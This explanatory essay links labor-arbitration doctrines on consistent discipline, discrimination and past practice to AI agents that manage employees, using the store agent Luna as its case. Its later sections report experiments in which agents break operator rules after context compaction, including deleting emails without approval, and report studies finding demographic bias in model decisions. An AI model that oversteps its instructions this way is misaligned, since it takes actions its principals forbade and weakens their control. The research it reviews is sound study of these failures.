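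The word "knowingly" would matter a great deal for an agent that forgets. Suppose an agent in a federal office warns one employee for being late but overlooks another's lateness because the attendance rule has dropped out of its context window. It has treated them differently, but perhaps not knowingly. In the private-sector awards, arbitrators seemed to care little whether the employer had meant to favor anyone. The same lapse could therefore save the job of a worker under a union contract but not help a federal employee.

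The MSPB's *Determining the Appropriate Penalty for Federal Employees Charged With Misconduct* (2026) has since dropped the requirement to consider all 12 factors in every case. Under the rule, the Board judges the penalty by the totality of the circumstances. FEDmanager's *MSPB Finalizes Rule Overhauling Federal Employee Discipline Appeals* gives October 5, 2026 as the effective date; appeals pending by then stay under the old framework. Employees may still raise any factor material to their case, and Tully Legal, a law firm, expects consistency to remain one of them.

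Critics fear that this leaves too little to check a penalty against. The American Federation of Government Employees, a union, predicted an "analytical vacuum". Others argued that several safeguards of consistency would disappear at once if this change were combined with a separate proposal by the Office of Personnel Management, which would narrow the range of comparators and abolish agencies' penalty tables, the lists that match offenses to usual penalties. The concern is serious because, although a worker can still argue that a colleague received less, the argument is much harder to make without a table of usual penalties and with fewer colleagues to compare.

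### Uneven enforcement as evidence of discrimination

Workers without a union contract or a government job usually can't demand even-handed discipline as such. An at-will employer may dismiss one latecomer and keep another for no good reason, but not because of race, sex, religion or another legally protected characteristic. Uneven enforcement is therefore evidence about motive. If the employer overlooked the same conduct in somebody of another race, lateness may not have been the real reason for the dismissal. Lawyers call such a false reason a pretext.

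Courts often organize the evidence with a method from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), a US Supreme Court case. Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at an aircraft maker in a general layoff. He protested against the company's hiring practices by joining a "stall-in", in which drivers stopped their cars to block the roads to the plant. The company later advertised for mechanics and turned Green down when he applied.

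Green first had to make a basic (prima facie) case. He did so by showing that he belonged to a racial minority, that he had applied and was qualified, that the company rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. Dismissed workers often make this case by showing that they were doing the job adequately and that the employer treated a similar colleague outside their group better.

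The company then had to state a legitimate reason, and it named the stall-in. The Supreme Court made clear in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) that the employer need only produce evidence of a reason at this step, and that the worker always has to persuade the court that discrimination occurred.

Finally, Green was entitled to show that the stated reason was a pretext. The justices considered it especially relevant whether the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something about as serious as the stall-in. They sent the case back for a hearing on this, and the company eventually won. When a worker disproves the employer's reason, a judge or jury may infer discrimination but doesn't have to.

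The cases being compared don't have to match perfectly here either. In *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation Co.* (1976), a company accused three workers of stealing antifreeze from a shipment. It dismissed the two white workers and kept the Black one. The Supreme Court let the white workers' claim go ahead and held that they did not have to show precisely equal guilt.

Some appeals courts nevertheless demanded extra evidence from members of majority groups. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2025 in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague and then her own post to a gay man. A lower court rejected her claim because she had not shown background circumstances suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The justices unanimously held that the law sets the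 same standard for everyone. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, also questioned whether courts should keep using the *McDonnell Douglas* method. An employer that enforces a rule unevenly can therefore face legal risk whichever group it treats more leniently.

Nothing in the accounts of the Luna dismissal points to discrimination. If an employee brought a discrimination claim against an agent's operator, the operator could easily state a reason but might struggle to show that it was the agent's real one. A language model asked weeks later why it acted can give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. If asked twice, it may give two different reasons, and courts often treat shifting explanations as a sign of pretext. A reason that the agent recorded when it acted would be much better evidence, though it too could be incomplete.

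### Whether language models treat like cases alike

In the replays of Luna's decision, GPT-4o recommended dismissal in 20% of its runs, although the facts were the same each time. If it judged two employees with identical files at that rate, there would be a 32% chance that it recommended dismissing one and keeping the other (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). An arbitrator would find it hard to call this even-handed, even though random variation isn't discrimination.

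Other experiments change a detail that should not matter and check whether the decision changes. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Language Model Discrimination in Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) wrote 70 scenarios in which someone has to decide about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They gave Anthropic's Claude 2 each scenario with 135 combinations of the person's age, gender and race, for a total of 9,450 prompts. The model tended to favor women and nonwhite people and to disfavor people over 60. Telling it in the prompt that discrimination is illegal greatly reduced the differences.

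Such instructions worked less well in realistic settings. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen job applicants whose names or other details suggested race and gender. With simple prompts, a warning against bias removed the gaps. When the researchers added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be very selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black and female applicants. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. After *Ames*, an employer could not treat this bias as harmless because of its direction. In models whose internals they could edit, the researchers reduced the gap to below 2.5% by suppressing the internal signals for race and gender.

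Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave models and people the same moral dilemmas and reversed the question. Most of the models leaned toward answering "no" to both versions, so their advice changed with the wording. The human participants did not show this bias. If an agent has the same bias, an employee's job could depend on whether somebody asks "Should we dismiss this person?" or "Should we keep this person?" Andon Labs asked Luna the second kind of question, whether the employee was "really the right fit".

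The order in which a model receives facts can also affect its accuracy. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Chi and colleagues shuffled the facts in logic problems without changing the answer, and accuracy fell by more than 30% in some cases. An agent likewise receives attendance records, complaints and excuses in whatever order people send them.

One experiment, however, suggests that an agent might resist the favoritism that arbitrators worry about in a foreman. For *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. But the experiment tested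 only one model on one case, and an agent can follow precedent only if it has the earlier decisions in its context.

Newer models have replaced all the models tested in these experiments, so the percentages don't apply to an agent deployed today. But an operator can repeat the tests on its own agent, using its own rules and real cases.

### Why an agent supplies more comparators

A human manager who decides ten lateness cases in a year leaves 45 pairs of cases to compare. An agent that decides 10,000 refund requests leaves about 50 million pairs. Most of them will have little in common, but if only one in a thousand is a close match, a customer or a lawyer has about 50,000 to choose from.

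Even a very reliable agent can produce many comparators. If it wrongly approves just 1% of 10,000 requests that its rule requires it to refuse, 100 people have received something that it denied to the rest. Customers have no grievance procedure, and most can't complain merely because someone else was approved. But discrimination law protects them in areas such as lending and housing, where a few well-chosen pairs of cases could make a consistent agent look biased. Under the reasoning in *Singh*, one lenient decision should not prevent a stricter one. With thousands of cases, using statistical tests to compare how often the agent enforces the rule for each group makes more sense than arguing about individual pairs.

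An agent also weakens a common objection to comparators. Employers often argue that two workers answered to different supervisors, who may honestly have seen similar conduct differently. If one agent with one set of instructions manages 200 branches, every worker has the same supervisor. An operator could reply that each branch runs a separate copy with its own memory. That reply is stronger if the copies hold different rules or records than if they differ only because some forgot.

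All of this depends on the records, and Luna's were incomplete. If Luna had logged every late arrival by one worker but only a third of another's, the first worker would have looked much worse than the second. A comparison based on those files would have accepted that difference as a valid reason to treat the two differently, even though logging them unevenly was already unequal treatment.

An operator can also create a comparator that is hardly possible with a human manager. If it has saved what the agent had in its context window, it can run the decision again with only the employee's name changed. It has to use the same version of the model and run the case many times under each name, or it may mistake random variation for bias. A persistent gap between the outcomes would be stronger evidence than most human comparators provide, because no difference in record, service or provocation could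 explain it. The result would also put the operator on notice, so it could no longer claim ignorance if it left the agent in charge of discipline.

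## When does a run of exceptions become the rule?

Workers sometimes want an employer's leniency to continue, not just protection from sudden punishment when it stops. If a factory has for 15 years let workers leave their machines ten minutes early to wash, their union may claim that they are entitled to the ten minutes, even though no contract mentions them. Arbitrators call a clear, repeated and mutually accepted way of doing things a past practice, and it can be as binding as a contract term. An employer can revive a neglected rule by giving notice, but notice alone usually doesn't end a binding practice.

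### What makes a practice

The standard account of the doctrine is *Past Practice and the Administration of Collective Bargaining Agreements*, a 1961 paper by the Detroit arbitrator Mittenthal. He described a practice as the "understood and accepted way of doing things" over a long period. It must be clear and consistent, so a response that people contradict as often as they follow it doesn't qualify. It must also recur over time, though Mittenthal thought no formula could set how often or for how long. Employees and supervisors must both know about it and regard it as the correct way to handle the situation. If neither side objects for years, an arbitrator may infer that both accept it, but constant complaints usually rule that out.

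According to *Winning Past Practice Grievances*, the union UE's guide for its shop stewards, something that happened five times four years ago and never since is a weak practice, while a half day off before Christmas in each of seven years could be a valid one. But a long history isn't always enough to establish a practice. In *Association of Cleveland Fire Fighters v. City of Cleveland*, the majority found no established practice, although a dissenting judge counted 22 years without a grievance.

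A practice extends only to the circumstances that produced it. Mittenthal imagined a plant that had worked 40 hours a week for years, with one department always doing certain extra jobs at overtime rates. Hours then fall to 32, and the company shares the extra jobs with other departments. The union says the practice entitles the department to the work, while the company says it does so only when the work is done at overtime rates. Mittenthal would accept the company's narrower version unless the union could show that the practice was meant to keep the work in that department.

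Proving a practice is often harder than describing it. Harry Shulman, who decided disputes between Ford and the United Automobile Workers, complained that each side's witnesses remembered only the occasions that helped their side. Written records can settle whether a practice existed, but in 1961 few companies kept records of schedules and work assignments for long. Arbitrators therefore found practices mostly where the two sides largely agreed about what had happened. The UE guide's example of good evidence is a union's documentation of more than 100 personal phone calls in five years. POAM's *What Constitutes a Past Practice*, written for police unions, warns that arbitrators distrust a witness who says "it was my understanding that".

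### What a practice can change

The least controversial use of past practice is to interpret vague wording. Suppose a contract provides overtime pay for "any work over eight hours in a day". An employee works from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on Monday and from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. on Tuesday. If "day" means a calendar day, the company owes no overtime. If it means the 24 hours from the employee's usual starting time, the first two hours on Tuesday count toward Monday's total and earn overtime. An arbitrator can resolve this by asking how the company has paid for such shifts before.

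Practice also gives meaning to general terms such as "just cause." In one of Mittenthal's examples, a plant has always overlooked lateness of under five minutes, so the company probably lacks just cause to punish such lateness without first giving notice.

Letting a practice prevail over wording that seems clear is more controversial. Benjamin Aaron, another arbitrator, proposed a test case in which a contract says that seniority governs "only" promotions, downgrading, layoffs and transfers. For five years the company has also assigned overtime by seniority, and now it stops. The union loses on a plain reading because overtime isn't on the list. But the negotiators may never have thought about overtime, or may have copied the clause from another contract, and in either case Aaron would let the practice prevail. Mittenthal agreed, provided there was strong evidence that both sides had in effect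 agreed to the change. On this view, the agreement changes the contract, and the practice is only evidence of that agreement.

Arbitrators have also enforced practices that the contract doesn't mention. They have stopped employers from withdrawing paid lunch periods, maternity leave, free milk and cheap electricity for workers' homes. They usually reason that the negotiators knew about these benefits and bargained on the assumption that the benefits would continue. Shulman doubted that employers and unions generally share this assumption. He suspected that many negotiations would collapse if either side insisted on writing it into the contract.

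In a 1952 Ford award, Shulman proposed a different test. A practice that rests on mutual agreement binds both sides until they agree to change it. But many habits start by accident or because a manager finds them convenient. Shulman called these "present ways, not prescribed ways, of doing things", and managers who were free to choose them remain free to replace them. Otherwise, a company could spend months negotiating a contract while unknowingly committing itself to more important things that nobody had discussed.

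Mittenthal adopted this test, but admitted that it doesn't settle how much silence amounts to agreement. He thought arbitrators would infer agreement more readily for employee benefits than for the way managers run a plant. In his later examples, arbitrators would probably infer it for a long-standing paid lunch but not for a day shift that has always started at 8 a.m., and they would disagree about an annual Thanksgiving turkey.

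Arbitrators look at whether supervisors opposed a practice or enforced it, as two awards about washing up show. Wallen reviews both in *The Silent Contract vs. Express Provisions*. At Bethlehem Steel, supervisors repeatedly tried to stop workers from washing before the end of the shift, but mostly failed. The arbitrator found no practice, because laxity in enforcing a reasonable rule doesn't create one. At Goodyear, workers who handled lamp black, a sooty pigment, had for 17 years left 30 minutes early to wash, and supervisors had made anyone who took longer keep to the half hour. The company could not cut the time to 20 minutes, because its own supervisors had been enforcing the practice.

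### The case for the written contract

John Hogan, an economist who commented on Mittenthal's paper, thought that arbitrators should rarely let practice override clear language. A company may decline to enforce a right to keep good relations with its workers, and a union may let a breach pass because arbitration is expensive. If arbitrators treated this restraint as giving up the right, both sides would have to insist on every right they had. Hogan concluded that a party that fails to enforce a right normally keeps both the right and the power to enforce it later.

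Wallen objected that if departures from a contract could amend it, the people who negotiated it would lose control within their own organization. They usually work far from the shop floor and can use the contract's clear wording to correct subordinates who stray from it. Wallen would treat a departure from clear language as a change to the contract only if people with the power to make contracts had known about it and approved it. Alex Elson, a lawyer who also commented on the paper, pointed out that this affects workers too. Union members often vote on a contract, and it would be odd if one shop steward's inaction could then change it.

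These objections largely prevailed. Mittenthal (1994), in *The Ever-Present Past*, reported that most arbitrators now followed clear contract wording even over a practice both sides had accepted, the opposite of what he had expected in 1961. Contracts had also grown from 30 pages to 100 and absorbed many old practices, so fewer disputes depended on custom. Lankford, in *The Two Sources of Past Practice*, points out that people cite this reassessment less often than the original paper, which can make the doctrine look stronger than it is. The union MCO also tells its members, in *Handling Past Practices Disputes*, that awards favoring practice over contrary wording are exceptions.

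Employers had meanwhile learned to write contracts that excluded unwritten practices. General Electric's contract with one union stated that it contained every obligation and that no others could be implied. Mittenthal thought this would defeat a claim to an unwritten ten-minute washing break. A contract between an auto parts maker and the United Automobile Workers went further and abolished all past practices that it didn't spell out.

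As a compromise, steel industry contracts protected "local working conditions", including unwritten ones, but a new local practice could modify the contract only if top company and union officials approved it.

### How a practice ends

An unwritten benefit that has become binding lasts until the contract expires. To end it, the employer must tell the union during negotiations that it no longer consents. The union then loses the benefit unless it gets it written into the new contract. The blog Arbitration Matters (2015) describes how 3M did this with a practice of giving employees work when none was available. The arbitrator, Mario Bognanno, rejected the union's claim because the company had withdrawn its consent during negotiations.

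An employer that announces the end of a practice must also act as if it has ended. The Minnesota Bureau of Mediation Services' *Master Summary Sheet* (2026) lists a dispute in which the city of Austin stopped giving certain salaried employees an hour off for each hour they worked beyond 40 a week. The arbitrator upheld the practice, which was more than 12 years old, and held that the city's later actions had undone its attempt to repudiate the practice.

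A practice that explains an ambiguous clause is harder to end. Whatever the employer says in negotiations, the clause keeps the meaning that practice gave it until the two sides agree to rewrite or drop it.

A practice can also lapse during a contract when its original reason disappears. Mittenthal described crane operators who get rest breaks while handling very hot materials. If heat is the only reason for the breaks, the company can stop giving them to an operator once it air-conditions that operator's cab. If the breaks exist because the work demands intense concentration, air conditioning doesn't justify stopping them.

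Discovering a mistake is different from a change in circumstances. Under the steel contracts, new equipment could justify cutting a five-man crew to four. But a company that realized late that four men had always been enough generally had to keep the fifth.

### Six appraisers and their vacation days

A dispute in Ramsey County, Minnesota, involved a practice that began as an oversight. In 1969 the county gave some employees, including its senior real estate appraisers, extra vacation. In return, they earned only their normal rate for overtime, and only when the county had specifically authorized it. In 1975 a union contract replaced this arrangement with fewer vacation days and overtime at one and a half times the normal rate. Under its terms, the contract's policies applied uniformly to everyone it covered.

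Six appraisers hired before the contract nevertheless kept earning vacation at the old rate through at least two more agreements. The county said it noticed this only in March 1979, when it moved its personnel records to a computer, and it immediately put the six on the contract rate. The union filed a grievance.

In *Ramsey County v. AFSCME, Council 91, Local 8* (Amdahl, 1981), the arbitrator accepted that the contract's wording was clear but found a binding practice. Amdahl lists the four elements of such a practice as mutuality, specificity, duration and reliance.

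Specificity and duration were easy to establish, since six identifiable people had earned vacation at a fixed rate for about four years under the new contract. To show reliance, the union argued that the appraisers had not claimed overtime pay they would otherwise have been due.

Mutuality was harder to show because the county called the arrangement a mistake. According to testimony, the union had not raised the old policy in negotiations because the county had assured it that the policy would continue. The arbitrator saw some sign of such an understanding but did not specifically find an oral agreement. He also noted the county's admission that its personnel office could have discovered the discrepancy. He let the six keep their old vacation rate, but only together with the old limits on overtime, so they could not combine the better terms of each arrangement.

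A trial judge threw out the award, and the Minnesota Supreme Court restored it. Writing for the court, Amdahl concluded only that the award could rationally be derived from the contract and the parties' conduct, without saying that the arbitrator was right. In a footnote on the county's ignorance, he wrote that a course of conduct means nothing if a party didn't know about it, but that an arbitrator may infer acceptance if the party should have known.

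Justice Peterson dissented, arguing that a practice is more than "mere inadvertence", that nobody had shown the county actually knew, and that it had acted promptly once it found out. He would have let an arbitrator protect the vacation the six had already earned, but not their claim to the old rate in future.

Peterson's view of clear contract language is closer to what Mittenthal reported in 1994. The award looks most convincing where it rests on the county's assurances and the overtime the appraisers gave up. Without these, there would be only a payroll error that went unnoticed for four years, which hardly seems enough to bind an employer in future.

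### Whose knowledge counts when an agent acts

An agent's rules can also change through use. Rule drift is a lasting change in how an agent applies a rule whose text stays the same. The doctrine of past practice can help determine whether the drift has changed the rule itself or is only a series of lapses. Luna's shop had no union contract, so the doctrine didn't apply there, but its tests still help distinguish a practice from neglect.

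Luna's authority is the first reason to think that excusing lateness had become a practice at Andon Market. In its April post, Andon Market said that Luna made most of its decisions without human input, including changes to employees' schedules. Employees therefore had good reason to believe Luna spoke for the shop on attendance. Luna let most of one employee's late arrivals pass and, according to 凤凰网, told the employee not to worry too much about them.

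The operator could not easily claim ignorance either. In May, the founders spoke of "monitoring every interaction, analyzing the traces" in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Nine months earlier, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) said the company's vending machine network was small enough for people to check almost every customer interaction by hand. A company that watches its agents this closely should have noticed an employee who was late to three shifts in four, and "should have known" was enough in Ramsey County.

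Andon Labs would have a strong reply. Twenty-three shifts are a short history for a practice. Employees also normally regard lateness as a fault, even when a manager forgives it, and telling someone not to worry about it still treats it as a fault. If Luna did issue several warnings and then took no disciplinary action, as 凤凰网 also reports, the shop looks more like Bethlehem Steel, where supervisors objected in vain, than Goodyear, where they enforced the half hour. Management also has ordinary discretion over how strictly to enforce an attendance rule. On these facts, an arbitrator would very probably find that management had neglected to enforce the rule, not that it had created a right to keep arriving late.

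But the employee might not need to prove such a right. Mittenthal wrote in 1994 that mutual agreement matters when a practice stands alone as a condition of employment, but not when it only clarifies vague language or gives content to a general term. The unpunished lateness could therefore help show what just cause meant in that shop, even if nobody had agreed to it. It could also help interpret the handbook. If Luna's six log entries turned out to be the six longest delays, for example, the employee could argue that "late" had come to mean more than a few minutes late.

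#### What an agent knows from its logs

Luna must have had each late arrival in its context window when logging it. But it may never have looked at all six together, and it did not have the handbook in view to compare them with. It probably didn't know, in the everyday sense, that the employee had passed the limit.

Even if an agent didn't know about a run of exceptions, perhaps it should have. A foreman has little excuse for forgetting what is in the attendance book, and an agent can search its files faster than a foreman can leaf through a book. But an agent may store millions of messages, and treating everything in its logs as knowledge would go too far, because any error it repeated would then count as something it had accepted. A more reasonable test is whether a competent manager would have reviewed the records. Luna's rule required it to count late arrivals, so it should have reviewed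 the attendance log. It would not be expected to find a pattern that appears only after someone compares thousands of refund conversations.

It also matters who holds the records. In *Lafarge Canada Inc. and International Brotherhood of Boilermakers, Lodge D385* (Noonan, 2020), a Canadian cement company argued that its union must have known about certain irregular shifts because there had been hundreds of written notices about them. The union answered that the company had sent the notices only to individual workers. Noonan rejected the company's claim to unrestricted control over shifts, relying on the contract as a whole, the bargaining history and past practice. The union's answer would be a good one for employees or customers who have no access to an agent's logs, but a poor one for an operator, which can read them at any time.

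#### Whether the operator's silence is acceptance

An operator's silence suggests acceptance only if it would have objected when it disagreed. According to Ynetnews, Andon Labs said its people step in only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. Under that policy, its silence about the lateness would be weak evidence of acceptance, since it would have stayed silent about any legal and ethical decision, even one it disliked. But the company stepped in to ask Luna to reconsider the employee, and again to require a reference for the replacement. An employee could fairly argue that the company would have objected to the lateness earlier if it had minded.

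Even genuine acceptance of a practice counts only within the authority of the person who gave it. Mittenthal admitted in 1994 that his first paper had overlooked this. In a plant of 5,000 workers, he wrote, officials in one department cannot bind the whole plant, and a practice can be claimed as plantwide only if plantwide representatives knew or should have known about it. If an operator runs 200 shops and each has its own copy of the agent, a habit in one shop resembles a department's habit. If all 200 share one agent and one set of files, the operator will find it harder to call the habit local.

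The number of repetitions can also mislead. An agent could approve 1,000 late refunds in a weekend. But a long history is required partly to give the other side time to notice and object, and a weekend gives the operator almost none. Models also tend to imitate their own earlier output, so 1,000 identical decisions may all follow from one early mistake. Twenty decisions by a foreman over five years would be better evidence of a considered practice.

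#### Whether staff and customers could rely on the pattern

Employees who work side by side can see how a manager treats lateness and plan around it. The appraisers who didn't claim overtime are a good model of reliance because they gave up something they could have had. An employee managed by an agent might similarly turn down a more convenient shift because the agent has always tolerated late starts on the current one.

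Customers have no collective contract, but ordinary contract law sometimes reaches a similar result. Elson cited a 1951 federal appeals case about a farmers' cooperative whose contract named two methods of paying producers. The cooperative had used a third method from the start, and the court held that both sides had changed the contract by their conduct. A café that buys supplies from an agent might make the same argument if the written terms require payment in 30 days and the agent has for years accepted payment in 60 days. A one-time customer could not, because they don't know how the agent treated others and so can't have relied on it.

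Recorded exceptions create a different risk for the operator, because they show that the agent knowingly departed from the rule. An operator that reads a log of 40 exceptions for the same bus delay and never objects will struggle to deny that it accepted them. The recorded reason also limits what the employees can claim. If the agent excused the delays because of roadworks, the practice covers only delays that the roadworks caused and ends when the road reopens.

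## Why does an AI agent stop applying a rule that it wrote?

An agent can stop applying one of its own rules without deciding to. The best-documented cause is that the rule drops out of the context window and nothing leads the agent to look it up again. An agent can also apply a rule to the wrong case, copy its own earlier lapses, or behave differently after its operator changes the model. Most of the experiments on these causes date from 2026, and their quality varies a lot. In nearly all of them, someone else wrote the agent's rules, so they are only indirect evidence about self-written rules like Luna's.

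### The rule drops out of a summary

When an agent's history nearly fills its context window, the software around the model usually has a language model summarize the conversation, and the agent continues with the summary in place of the conversation. Engineers call this compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the vast majority of popular agents do it in much the same way, so the problem comes from how agents are designed rather than from one company's model.

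The summary is meant to help the agent finish its current task, so the summarizing model may leave out a rule about some future event. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this on seven models. Each model received a rule, such as never to send email outside the company, did other work, and then got a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it stayed in the context window. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of the episodes, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

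Agents seem to break the rule because its text is missing from the summary. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't. In a smaller test, Chen deleted the rule from a summary by hand, and GLM-5.1 then broke it 60% of the time, but never when the rule was restored. GLM-5.1 also followed the rule throughout a long conversation without compaction, which suggests that length alone doesn't cause violations. However, that conversation had only about 5,900 tokens (the word fragments that models read), which is short for an agent.

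Self-imposed rules are probably more vulnerable to compaction than most. In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms that models often follow anyway because of their training. Models don't learn in training that a third late arrival at one particular shop calls for a written warning. Rules in the system message did not decay, because the software doesn't compact that message. The same rules decayed by 45 points in a memory entry and by 50 points in a user's message. Operators can put their rules in the system message, but an agent's own rules are more likely to end up in its notes.

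An agent that runs for months compacts its history many times, and the losses build up. In Chen's experiment, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, took 20 real sets of agent instructions from public code repositories and had models repeatedly shorten them by half. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the compaction command of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 53% of the safety rules survived one round and 10% survived five, even though the model was prompted to keep every safety rule word for word. If each round had dropped 47% of the rules at random, about 4% would have been left after five (0.53 to the fifth power), so rules that survived the early rounds were somewhat more likely to survive later ones.

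These figures probably overstate the loss in normal use. The researchers required each compression to halve the text, and they cut off anything over that limit before they counted. They also compressed the instruction files, which a working agent can usually reread from disk.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied longer and more realistic work by asking agents to rebuild existing command-line programs. They gave the agents three rules at the start: don't copy the original, don't go online, and write an original program rather than a wrapper around the old one. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, although the instructions for writing the summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

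The same researchers examined 44 sessions in which real users worked with a coding agent. The summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. They lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A likely reason is that the agent can tell from the half-finished program on disk what it is building, but not how it is supposed to behave. An attendance policy is easy to lose for the same reason, because the shop's stock and invoices contain no trace of it.

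Lost text doesn't explain every violation, however. In the program-building runs, the cheating began before the first compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterward, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. Only 25 of the summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries had lost it, or 37%, which is close to Chen's figure, but also in two of the 25 sessions whose summaries had kept it. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions.

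Across their wider set of experiments, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of the instructions the researchers had inserted, compared with 81% in the real coding sessions. The wider experiments mostly used smaller models and often padded the history with unrelated conversations, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to a well-built agent. The researchers also noticed that an instruction was more likely to survive if the agent restated it while working, which suggests that applying a rule helps to preserve it. If Luna had issued the first warning on time, that warning would have put the rule back into the conversation, as would each later one.

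Compaction could have caused Luna's lapse. The handbook's text was in Luna's window when Luna wrote it. Orders, invoices and messages would then have filled the window, and a summary would have replaced its contents. If the summary listed the staff and the open orders but not the threshold of three late arrivals, the window would have contained nothing about a warning when the employee came late for the third time. Each later summary would have drawn on the one before it, so the rule would not have come back by itself.

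### The rule is in memory, but the agent doesn't look it up

Compaction doesn't change a handbook saved as a file, so the agent could reread it. But something has to prompt the agent to reread it, and a good summary may make that less likely. *CliffCompaction* (2026), which proposes a different way to shorten histories, reports that when a summary gets most things right, the model treats it as complete and doesn't go back to the original documents.

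In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) gave a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 a memory store with four notes relevant to its task, tools for searching the store, and guidance on using it. The agent worked for 114 turns and never opened the store. In two other runs, the software put an index of the notes into the agent's context window, and both agents then searched the store themselves.

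The comparison is suggestive but small. Only one run tested whether the agent would look up notes on its own, and those notes contained facts, not rules. Agents without notes completed the same task, so this agent may have had little reason to look. Saha was also arguing for software that delivers notes automatically, and the result favors that design.

Even when a rule is in the context window, the agent may not act on it. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something at the right moment, as opposed to remembering it when asked. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with the same conversations. In one example, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and later says that they have arrived. The assistant should then mention the cello. OpenAI's GPT-4o could answer direct questions about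 such facts at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. But it raised them unprompted in over 90% of cases in the shortest conversations and under 40% in the longest.

The model handled rules better than other kinds of information. When users had stated a policy and later proposed something that broke it, the model still objected in about 90% of the longest conversations. The researchers attribute this to the later message usually repeating words from the policy. An employee's message may not repeat the rule's words. For example, someone who arrives at 10:40 and writes "I'm in, where are the tote bags?" doesn't mention lateness and also gives the agent something else to do. In the experiment's shorter conversations, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 63% to 22% when the important message also contained an unrelated request.

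Searching a memory store has a similar weakness, since a typical store returns entries that resemble the query. In an example from *Keep It InMind* (2026), a user who has a cat asks about lilies, which are toxic to cats. A search for lilies doesn't find the cat, so the agent would have to think of searching for cats. *MemAudit* (2026) compared everything that memory systems had stored with what their normal searches returned, and found that the searches often missed relevant evidence in the store. Even when a search succeeds, the agent must still decide whether it is time to act. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has been asked to share slides later. The agent may recall the request during a conversation about revisions, while the slides are still unfinished.

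*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) simulated a week in which agents had to carry out delayed tasks, such as taking medicine at 21:00, during other activities. It tested eight models in eight setups, with a score that penalized missed and mistimed actions. The best setup averaged 65%. No setup exceeded 50% on tasks that came up on one day and fell due on another, although the week contained only seven of these. The agents did worst when they had to check a source such as email on their own initiative to learn that a task was due. The best setup caught about 17% of such tasks, excluding those that needed only a look at the clock.

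Luna's attendance rule required this kind of initiative. Employees rarely report their own lateness, so Luna had to check the cameras or the opening time against the rota and record the result. It then had to consider whether a policy applied, open the handbook, and count the late arrivals from the past 30 days. If it skipped any step, the warning did not go out, but the rest of the shop kept working. In the six cases that Luna logged, it probably never searched for a policy. The wording was probably not the obstacle, because an entry about a late arrival closely resembles an attendance policy, so a search would very likely have found the handbook.

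### The rule is in view but attached to the wrong case

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) separates two failures that researchers often group together as goal drift. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from the agent's later contexts, as when a summary omits a handbook and the agent doesn't reread it. In binding drift, the intention and its object are both present, but the agent connects them wrongly. For example, it might count one employee's late arrivals against a colleague, or start the 30 days on the wrong date.

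To measure them separately, Arjmandi built an agent for puzzle games. A language model proposed goals and experiments, while ordinary code turned them into a plan, stored the plan and checked the results. When Arjmandi turned off the plan storage, the agent's abandonment score rose from 0.00 to 1.00, meaning that it went from never abandoning its plan to departing from it at practically every step. Binding errors stayed at zero throughout, even when Arjmandi turned off the feature meant to prevent them.

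The result is less striking than it looks because, with the store off, the agent never saw the plan. Software worked out in the background what the plan would have been and scored the agent against it. Code also determined which object each move had hit, so binding errors had little chance to occur. The main comparison used one game and three runs per setting, and one of the three runs without the store produced no score. The agent completed no levels in any of Arjmandi's 52 runs. The distinction is still useful because the two failures need different repairs, but the experiment cannot show how common either failure is.

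A binding error can arise outside the model. In one of Arjmandi's runs, a software bug credited clicks to the wrong object 96 times, and the scores then looked like drift. In a shop, a scheduling program that recorded a late arrival under the wrong name could make an agent look inconsistent even if it applied its rule perfectly to the records it had.

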